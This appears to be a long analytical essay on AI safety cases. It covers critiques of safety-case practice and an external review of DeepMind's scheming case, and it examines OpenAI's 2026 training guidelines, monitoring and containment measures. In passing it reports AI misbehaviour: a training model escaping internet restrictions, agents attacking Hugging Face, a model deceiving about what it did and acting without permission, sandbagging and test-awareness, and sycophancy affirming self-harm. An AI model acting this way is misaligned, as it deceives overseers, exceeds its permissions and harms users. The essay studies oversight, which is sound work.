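
1. **The apologetic safety case.** The writers avoid uncomfortable truths about a system so that nobody has to face redesigning it. They admit that something doesn't work as intended and then explain why this is acceptable.
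2. **The document-centric view.** People treat producing a document as the aim.
3. **The approximation to the truth.** The argument ignores rough edges. For example, a box in a diagram claims that every identified hazard has been acceptably dealt with and refers the reader to a hazard log, where the position is less straightforward.
4. **The prescriptive safety case.** The work has become routine, and the writers offer a parade of detail that looks convincing without amounting to a compelling argument.
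5. **Safety case shelf-ware.** The document goes onto a shelf and nobody consults it again.
6. **The imbalance of skills.** An organisation has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge its assumptions.
7. **The illusion of pictures.** Complex, coloured diagrams dazzle the people who make them and the people who look at them.

Kelly was writing about safety cases in industry, so his traps apply to sketches only by extension. The trap he calls "the approximation to the truth" is the closest to overlooking a condition in an argument, because a reader who looks only at the box in the diagram never learns what the hazard log contains. An "imbalance of skills" makes the other traps more dangerous, because nobody asks the difficult questions.

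Kelly called the document-centric view of safety cases the biggest trap. He feared that organisations would spend a lot of money on a document that did nothing for safety, and thought nobody should feel reassured just because paper or computer files exist. A document can have all the expected headings but contain no argument or evidence.

If an official checks only whether an AI developer has a safety case, an outline with a top-level claim, a diagram and a list of planned evaluations might pass as easily as a completed case. To tell them apart, the official would have to ask which results exist.

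The illusion of pictures can mislead even people who look inside the file. Kelly observed that diagrams in GSN or CAE can make viewers overconfident, and that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours. Haddon-Cave describes GSN drawings that were yards long and barely stayed up on the wall, and he thinks people find false comfort in complexity.

Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, distinguish a safety case from the diagrams and reports that present it. They warn that a graphical depiction can create "an illusion of truth", in a passage Haddon-Cave quotes. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) similarly notes that GSN removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary prose but does not show whether the argument is good. Doubtful evidence at the bottom of one branch can weaken the whole case without changing the diagram.

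In a sketch, a box for a planned test can have the same shape and colour as a box for a finished one. The list of fallacies by Greenwell and colleagues does not cover the mistake of confusing the two. They left out "style over substance" because they classed it as an emotional appeal and assumed that safety arguments contain none. Kelly's trap is a reason to doubt that assumption. But a diagram can also make a gap easier to find than a long report would, as long as the writers leave the empty branches visible.

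### How well do people judge safety arguments?

Very few experiments test how readers respond to safety arguments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no research on how safety cases achieve their effects. The main study they found of whether safety cases are effective relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Such research is difficult because few safety cases are public, companies often cannot share their data, and managers are unlikely to pay for two versions of the same safety work so that researchers can compare them.

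The study by Greenwell and colleagues comes closest to a test of readers. Two of its four authors independently read three safety cases, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list. Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. For the Eurocontrol cases, the reviewers read only the GSN arguments, which were nine pages long in one case and two in the other.

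| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Faults on the final list | Faults both reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3, of which the reviewers later dropped 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Based on the published tallies, the two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 faults. They differed partly because of how they counted. The first case repeated one weak inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few while reviewer B marked every instance. But agreement is no higher without that category, since they agreed on only 4 of the remaining 29 faults. In the first case, each reviewer marked two instances of ambiguous language, and they chose different ones.

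Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement, and two people are far too few to show how well reviewers perform in general. But these two knew something about fallacies and were looking for them, so a minister or journalist who reads a sketch for its conclusion would probably notice less.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences how people structure the safety arguments they write. Hobbs later described it as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this bias as an objection to safety cases. A biased writer may produce a misleading diagram, but the experiment doesn't show how a reader would respond to it.

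BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that the wording of a question affects which problems engineers find. The company prepared safety arguments for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and each satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers instead listed every reason they could think of that the system might be unsafe, then tried to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the company had missed.

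One problem concerned an automatic check for errors in computer code. Programmers had to publish its results whenever they submitted a change for review. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed the process. But when asked if they could think of a time they hadn't, some remembered that they didn't always publish new results after revising a change. This is the company's own account and there was no comparison group, so other differences between the years may explain some of the improvement. Hobbs also admits that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes. But a reader of a sketch has a similar choice between asking whether the argument makes sense and asking which of its premises might be false.

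Graydon (2015) proposed experiments on whether writing safety arguments in formal logic improves them, and noted that formal logic might limit the audience to people who can read it. Testing whether readers mistake a conditional argument for a finding of safety would be simpler. Researchers could give one group a sketch with its conditions stated in the summary and another group the same sketch with the conditions only in the body. Both groups would then estimate how likely a particular model is to be safe. A higher average in the second group would directly measure false reassurance.

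## Do policy documents and news reports treat sketches as proof of safety?

Without an experiment on readers, the best evidence of how people understand sketches is what they write about them. If officials or journalists have mistaken a sketch for a finding that a model is safe, some of them have probably said so in writing. The main passages on safety cases in three prominent official and expert documents contain no clear example of this mistake, and neither does a newspaper account of how AI companies test their models. But some sentences leave it unclear whether the safety cases they mention exist, and one comes close to presenting companies' plans as a safeguard already in place.

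The first of the three documents is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, published by the UK government. The second is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. The third is AISI's 2024 research plans. An academic critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, helps trace how such documents cite the research. The comparison doesn't cover parliamentary papers, the text of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or press reports on the safety case guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026.

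A passage can fall into one of four groups. These invented sentences about the cyber template show the difference:

- **Correct description:** "Researchers have published a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk."
- **Unclear status:** "Researchers have developed a safety case for cyber risk." This could mean an outline or a finished argument about a real model.
- **Plan or method presented as a safeguard:** "Safety cases now protect power stations from AI-assisted hackers."
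- **Sketch presented as proof:** "A safety case has shown that frontier models pose no unacceptable cyber risk."

The table sorts each passage by its own wording, since people often quote a sentence without the paragraph around it.

| Document | Wording | What the wording refers to | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, table of methods | Recent literature "has explored safety cases for frontier AI systems" | Three papers about method | Correct description |
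| International AI Safety Report, glossary | "Developers or regulators can use safety cases as the basis for important decisions" | Safety cases in general; Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers in 2024 not to rely on them yet | Unclear status |
| International AI Safety Report, on company frameworks | Frameworks "commonly require" a capability test and then "a residual risk analysis or a safety case" | Voluntary policies that companies wrote for themselves | Unclear status, close to presenting a plan as a safeguard |
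| Singapore Consensus | A safety case is "used by an AI developer to model risks, state assumptions, and convincingly argue" that its system is safe | Four papers, including the two that brought the method to frontier AI | Unclear status |
| AISI's research plans | "we should not expect safety case sketches in 2024 to be high-confidence" | Sketches that AISI and its partners planned to write | Correct description |
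| AISI's research plans | Two developers "have highlighted safety cases as part of their approaches" | A sketch of a future policy at Anthropic and a planned precaution at Google DeepMind | Correct description |

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues list safety cases among fourteen methods for analysing and evaluating AI risk, along with benchmarks, audits and red-teaming. According to their table, numerous AI companies have their own red-teaming practices, whereas researchers have "explored" safety cases and certain company frameworks "reference" them. Someone skimming the table might miss this difference and assume that developers already use all fourteen methods, because the column describing them is meant to include "examples of use". One reason for the careful wording may be that John McDermid, Tim Kelly's colleague at York, is a co-author.

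The entry cites three papers: the two founding papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, and a 2025 AISI paper, *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. Buhl and colleagues' paper contains a sketch, but the entry doesn't mention it or draw any conclusion from it about a real model.

The sentence about company frameworks is the hardest to classify. These frameworks set out how developers plan to evaluate and control their most advanced models. Many of them ask developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards, and then to produce either a residual risk analysis or a safety case. A residual risk analysis estimates how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and need not have the structure of a safety case. The sentence would therefore be true even if only one framework mentioned safety cases and the rest asked for a residual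 risk analysis. The table of methods supports this cautious reading, since it cites only one framework that refers to safety cases, Google DeepMind's.

For details, Bengio and colleagues refer readers to another table, which summarises twelve companies' frameworks. The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft list risk levels and the corresponding precautions, but safety cases appear in none of the four. So the table doesn't support shortening the sentence to "AI companies commonly require safety cases".

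The word "require" could also mislead, since a requirement in a voluntary framework is only a promise. A stricter reader could reasonably say that this sentence presents a plan as a safeguard. The sentence belongs with the unclear passages because it describes the frameworks' requirements without claiming that anyone has complied.

Other passages in the same chapter discourage the stronger reading. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found companies had kept them unevenly. They add that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. They also warn that risks aren't necessarily low just because a red team finds no problems. Red-team results are often evidence in a safety case, so this warning would apply to a finished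 one too.

A summary website or a ranking of AI companies has less room for such caveats. It might mark a company as "committed" to safety cases because the company's framework mentions them. But the mention could be a definition, one option among several, or a plan for a future model.

The report also gives a second-hand account of the EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues describe the Code as voluntary and write that, for the most advanced models, it gives guidance on evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security, and reporting serious incidents. Their list doesn't include safety cases. This is weak evidence about the Code, because a short summary could easily omit them, and the Code may use another name for a similar document.

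### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and the EU's AI Office, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. They came from 13 countries. Casper and colleagues present it as a scientific agreement on research priorities and say it is "not a policy document". But its intended readers include policymakers, and it has a guide that sorts the priorities by policy area.

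Its sentence about safety cases could be a definition, in which case "used by an AI developer" describes what a safety case is for, or it could be a report of what developers do. If it is a report, the word "convincingly" is a problem because it suggests that developers have already made the argument successfully. The two founding papers give little support for this, since neither contains a finished safety case for a real model.

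The sentence more likely defines a safety case than describes a finished one. It ends a paragraph on structured ways of analysing risks that have not yet occurred, and Casper and colleagues write that these techniques are "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". They also write that a developer "needs" structured assessments to build a safety case, and that this work should cover the system's whole life and its interaction with the outside world.

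The same chapter gives strong reasons to doubt that anyone could now complete a convincing safety case for the most serious risks. Casper and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They explain that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. If a red team gets an assistant to help with 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests, the assistant will help with at least 10, but a more skilful team might succeed with 200. A safety case needs a figure that the true number is unlikely to exceed, so the developer has to argue separately that nobody could have done much better than the red team.

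The chapter gives two examples of this difficulty. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o was excessively flattering, and the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, in some users. More recently, Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its developer intended. The finding matters most for trustworthiness arguments, which depend on a model behaving as well in use as it does in tests.

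Someone who read only the sentence about safety cases might therefore have more confidence in them than someone who read the whole chapter.

### AISI on its own sketches

AISI describes sketches accurately, as expected of an organisation that planned to write them. In its research plans, it explains that anyone writing a safety case at the time would have to assume the results of future experiments or the arrival of new methods. It also acknowledges that researchers disagree widely about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. AISI saw that disagreement as a reason to publish sketches.

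One statement in the plans comes close to declaring real models safe, at least from certain risks. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities to cause severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments based on capability tests were therefore enough. AISI did not base this inability argument on a sketch, but the argument and the sketches appear on the same page, under the heading "Safety cases at AISI". A careless summary could combine them and report that AISI's safety cases had found existing models to be safe.

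AISI's statement is also dated. In July 2026, Casper and colleagues still judged that AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but they described growing evidence of the relevant capabilities and of models that change their behaviour when tested. Anyone who cites AISI's 2024 judgement as evidence about a model released two years later is relying on tests of a different model.

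### A newspaper account of safety testing

Kumari's article in India's *Business Standard*, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models with automated tests, red-teaming and expert review. She does not present any of these as a safety case.

Kumari is sceptical about what the tests prove. She reports Anthropic's point that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though someone in distress may need a sympathetic answer and help finding support. She also notes that a model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, and that much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models.

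Two of her sentences show how easily a plan can be confused with a practice. Near the start, she writes that OpenAI "combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework", which describes what the company does. Later, she writes only that the framework "describes the use of" such methods. The difference is probably harmless here, because OpenAI does run tests of this kind. It would matter for safety cases, because a framework can describe them before anyone at the company has written one.

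A journalist who doesn't discuss safety cases can't misdescribe them, so the article is poor evidence that journalists understand them. Press coverage of OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would be a better test. The headline "OpenAI to use safety cases in training" would leave their status unclear, while "OpenAI's safety cases keep training under control" would present the guidelines as a working safeguard.

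### Misunderstandings among specialists

The clearest misunderstanding in these sources concerns completed safety cases, and it comes from AI researchers. Bowen and colleagues cited a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard and wrote that evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan call this questionable. The ministry expects a supplier to keep a system's safety under review until it goes out of service, which Feakins and colleagues regard as one of the most basic principles of safety engineering.

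Bowen and colleagues argued that safety cases are insufficient, but they underestimated what a finished case demands. That is a different mistake from trusting a sketch too much. Feakins and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that recent work on AI safety cases may have misled Bowen and colleagues, because much of it focuses on the decision to release a model and covers little about how the developer built it or what happens after release.

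In another example, Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers weigh the safety case against a "risk case", the argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that the proposal was brief, and that the International AI Safety Report later cited it. They add that the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea's originators had meant them to replace safety cases. The example shows that a short suggestion in a research paper can reach an international report even when practitioners in another industry have rejected it, though nobody involved claimed that a model was safe.

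Feakins and colleagues correctly describe the published sketches as "theoretical", but one of their own sentences is ambiguous. They object that a claim about novel attacks in the cyber template "is supported by evidence instead of arguments". They mean that the diagram connects the claim directly to evidence without giving a reason in between. The template only names that evidence, so nothing yet supports the claim. Someone who read only the quoted sentence would probably think the evidence existed. A ministerial adviser summarising the template in a paragraph could easily write something similar, since safety specialists did so in a paper that criticises the sketches.

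### How much can three documents establish?

None of the passages presents a sketch as proof that a model is safe. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that leading international documents already make this mistake routinely, but it doesn't show that the mistake is rare elsewhere.

Suppose someone had picked the three official and expert documents at random from a large collection. If half the documents in it treated a sketch as proof, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of the three did. If one document in twenty did, a researcher would have to read 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

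The three were also not a random sample. Specialists wrote all of them, and AISI was describing its own work. Mistakes are more likely in documents by people further from the research, such as a briefing for a minister, a company's sales material or an answer to a parliamentary question. Some of these never become public. One clear example in a government paper or a major newspaper would show that the mistake happens, but not how often.

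A document's wording also doesn't reliably show what its readers believe. An official might read an accurate description of a sketch and still think that regulators have the problem under control, while another might read "safety cases, used by AI developers" and correctly assume that the method is at an early stage.

Mistaking a sketch for a completed safety case would do the most damage in a document that records a decision about a particular model, such as a decision to buy it for a hospital or allow its use in a power station. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus review evidence and set research priorities, but neither approves models. An official who cited a sketch in a purchasing decision would be relying on it in a way that neither document does.

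## What stands behind AI developers' statements about safety cases?

Some AI companies now mention safety cases when they explain how they decide whether to train, use or release a model. Such a company may have a finished safety case, a research paper, a set of instructions to its staff, or only an intention to produce a case. Finding out which requires knowing what the company promised, what it published and which decision the published document supported. For Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the decision is the hardest of these to identify from outside.

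### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2024, Google DeepMind was still planning to use safety cases as a precaution. A year later, Phuong and colleagues there published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with results from tests of that model. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Phuong and colleagues make an inability argument in two parts. They claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. They then claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its results on proxy tasks. If both claims are true, the model cannot do severe harm by scheming. The company's task is easier because it has to rule out only one ability, but this depends on the claim that a schemer needs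 both. If a less stealthy model could also do severe harm, a poor stealth score would be little evidence of safety.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review of what this case could support. Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week on it, or roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, although some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what the company had published.

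They also read the company's Frontier Safety Framework and the model card, a public summary of the model and its testing. They still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research, which Google DeepMind could have made clear with one sentence in the paper.

The reviewers' other findings show how far the published case was from the finished kind:

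| Part of a finished case | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| The system | No statement of whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| The setting | "Internal deployment", with no account of which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. It could mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
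| Supporting safety work | No hazard analysis or safety requirements published with the paper, though the company may have had them |
| Remaining doubts | A list of defeaters that the company itself thought important, with no estimate of the risk they left and no reason for accepting it |
| Period of validity | No account of what behaviour by the model would make the case invalid |

The missing expiry date is a bigger problem for this case than for many others. Some of the abilities that make up situational awareness and stealth also make an AI product more useful, so the company is working to improve abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers also say that, under the model card, if a model stays below the company's alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing lack that capability too.

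The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm" in the paper either. In other work, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-caused outage that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would be severe by the reviewers' definition but far below OpenAI's threshold. Someone who read that Gemini 2.5 Pro "cannot cause severe harm" would not know whether that ruled out such an outage.

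Phuong and colleagues cite "threat modelling and examples" to support their claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI models to employees. They also found a counterexample. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily. A label such as "threat modelling and examples" can mislead readers more than the blank boxes in the debate sketch, because it suggests that somebody has already done the work.

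### How strong were the test results?

The tests were real, so the reviewers assessed how strongly the results supported each claim. They considered whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, then chose one of five ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

They rated the evidence as moderate for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, and as weak for the broader claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the situational awareness tests the same two ratings.

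Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without top human-level stealth fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 20% of the time, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms (sandbags). Someone who was 50% confident in the narrow claim would become about 83% confident after seeing the model fail. But suppose a model that is dangerously stealthy in deployment, where it has more tools and time, would still fail these tests 70% of the time. The same failure would then raise confidence in the broader claim only from 50% to about 58%.

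The reviewers did not publish numbers of this kind because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

The reviewers judged the case as if the company had relied on it for a deployment decision, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique that Nancy Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias. A research paper can reasonably leave out a hazard analysis or a list of the teams that will use a model, but people deciding on deployment would need both. The reviewers' criticisms therefore depend partly on the company having used the paper for that decision, which nobody has confirmed.

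They also called the structure clear and the evaluations thoughtful, praised the company for publishing the evaluations, and found the paper more explicit about its argument and some of its own weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. But they wrote that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they discovered very early, and asked for the missing material before going further.

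On the public evidence, the document is a research safety case. It is more than a sketch, because the model and the test results are real. But it would be a guess to say that it was the reason Google DeepMind considered Gemini 2.5 Pro safe to deploy. The classification would change if Google DeepMind showed that someone had relied on the document when deciding to deploy the model.

### Anthropic's sketches and risk reports

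Anthropic's 2024 sketches were about an imaginary model, so they supported no decision about a model in use. The company has since written reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model undermines its developer's work or oversight. These include a pilot from the summer of 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot in October 2025 and the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues regard METR's reviews as the closest work to their own, but they mention as one difference that they had only limited engagement with the developer they were reviewing, which suggests that METR worked more closely with Anthropic.

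A risk report on a named model is more informative than a sketch because its conclusion applies to something that exists, but it may still not be a safety case. A developer could describe the model's capabilities, list its safeguards and judge the overall risk without connecting them in an argument that a reviewer could follow from evidence to conclusion. The report could also conclude that the risk is too high. "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" therefore means something quite different from "METR approved Anthropic's safety case", but a news story could easily replace one with the other.

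METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report is dated 12 March 2026, but Anthropic released the model in February, so the published review cannot have been a condition of the release. Anthropic may have finished its own assessment much earlier, and METR may have passed on comments before it published. To call the report a decision safety case, one would need to know that the people who approved the release had the report when they decided, and that they could have refused because of it.

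Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could presumably see when a risk report reached a company's executives and whether it changed anything. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He thinks their main job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

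On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Eight days later, OpenAI published its first detailed statement about safety cases, a set of guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This documentation would "ideally" reach the level of a safety case. Under this wording, a document could meet the requirement even if OpenAI itself would not call it a safety case.

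The guidelines are fairly specific about what the document should cover. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical layers:

- **Training for alignment.** Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit to earn rewards it doesn't deserve, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
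- **Containment.** The company secures both the sandbox (the closed environment in which a model runs) and the research systems around it, and keeps attacking them to find gaps.
- **Monitoring.** An automated system watches for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to conceal what it is doing. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so that investigators can rely on the records after an incident.

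The management rules resemble those of older industries more closely. As Bu describes them, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. The leader responsible for the training run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this when assessing that person's performance. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

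A document that had been through this process would have an owner, a critic, a decision tied to it and a way to withdraw it. It would qualify as a decision safety case even if outsiders thought its argument was poor. Its main institutional weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas a British defence project may have an independent auditor whom the contractor did not choose.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) calls the guidelines a good aspirational list. Mowshowitz thinks the industry would be far ahead of where it was if OpenAI really followed all of them, but he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that a company working through a list of known risks can still miss unlisted ones. The cyber template has the same problem with its lists of attacks.

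Two news articles about the guidelines differ in how clearly they present the safety work as unfinished. The Indian Express describes the guidelines as proposals and quotes OpenAI's admission that it is still building towards safety cases. Bu writes near the start that the company must complete a systematic safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run begins or continues, and mentions a little later that OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice. A reader who stopped after the opening might think the safeguard was already in force. Neither article claims that a safety case had shown a model to be safe.

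### From an aim to a process

By 18 November, 51 days after the guidelines, OpenAI's description had changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI adds that these requirements slow its releases.

This could mean that OpenAI has completed safety cases for particular training runs and that senior leaders have approved them. It could also mean that staff now follow a procedure of that name and produce documents of varying quality, since a company can introduce a process before anyone has completed it. OpenAI may have made rapid progress in seven weeks, or it may have started to use the term for documents it would previously have said fell short.

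OpenAI describes three stages in the same post. Researchers first train and test a model in closed environments, employees then use it for practical work, and the company then releases it to customers. A model needs a "safety review" to move from one stage to the next. A safety review need not be a safety case, and OpenAI writes only that the determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI doesn't claim that every released model has a safety case, though a reader could conclude this by combining the sentence about safety cases with the one about reviews.

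Other evidence suggests that the process is real. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (2026), an article by The Insider, a Russian news outlet, describes a system that tracks every research job run on OpenAI's models. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce any output. Staff can halt a job within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it works again. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved *обоснование безопасности*, or safety justification, probably a translation of "safety case".

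If so, OpenAI has tied safety cases to decisions more tightly than the older industries do, because its software can block a job that lacks one. But the software can check only that someone has approved a justification, not whether it is any good. A large laboratory runs so many experiments that few could have a justification as thorough as a nuclear plant's. One document might cover hundreds of similar jobs, which would be sensible if the jobs really were similar.

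OpenAI's decision to resume training is harder to interpret. According to The Insider, the company restarted on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. Three days earlier, it had written that documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the restart is the first decision for which one would expect such a document. The Insider mentions the loss of internet access, which is a real safeguard, but does not connect the restart to a safety case.

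OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public at about the same time as the guidelines, and its basis is easier to trace. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Bad test results were enough to stop this release, but a decision to release a model requires a more complete argument, because good results on some tests don't show how the model will behave in other situations.

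### Who outside OpenAI will see the safety cases?

Two days before the November statement, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases", and it promises to give Transluce "safety case documentation". This is the clearest sign that OpenAI has written material it calls safety cases and that someone outside the company will read at least some of it.

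Transluce reads the material, but its task is to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations for the later stages of training, not to review the whole safety case. Those evaluations may supply much of the evidence in a safety case, so a poor verdict on them would weaken it. Even if Transluce approved them, it would not have examined the rest of the argument, including the containment measures and whatever risk threshold the company uses. Mowshowitz says that this first engagement lasts six weeks and that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

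Apollo Research comes closer to reviewing an argument. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

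These could easily be sub-claims in a safety case. The first three would support an argument that the models are trustworthy, and the fourth would provide some protection if that argument were wrong. Apollo Research plans to publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

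The other two assessments have less to do with safety cases. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for choosing which employees Apollo Research may speak to, and for letting Transluce see only the models, safety documents and researchers it has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to be wary of its tone but doesn't affect these details. Mowshowitz is pleased that the assessments are happening and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but he objects that their access falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam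 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they may not show whether its safety cases govern its decisions. An assessor could find the safety cases excellent without learning whether each training run had one before it began. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second engagement in early 2027, which may help because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

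Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Barrett and colleagues had needed four person-months for a single published paper.

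In mid-November 2026, these assessments were at an early stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes their reports as still to come. OpenAI's announcements showed that it had a process and some documentation, and that an outside organisation would see part of that documentation. They did not present a completed safety case for a named model.

OpenAI could fully comply with its September guidelines without publishing any safety case. According to Bu, the company must open its safety cases to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to verify them, but it has a duty to tell the public only about the findings of investigations into serious incidents. There are good reasons to keep parts of a safety case confidential, since a full description of a sandbox would help anyone trying to break out of it. But the public may then have to rely on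 OpenAI's word, or an auditor's, that a case exists and is complete.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

A company's framework, even a voluntary one, is a better guide to its obligations than a blog post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only Google DeepMind's framework as referring to safety cases.

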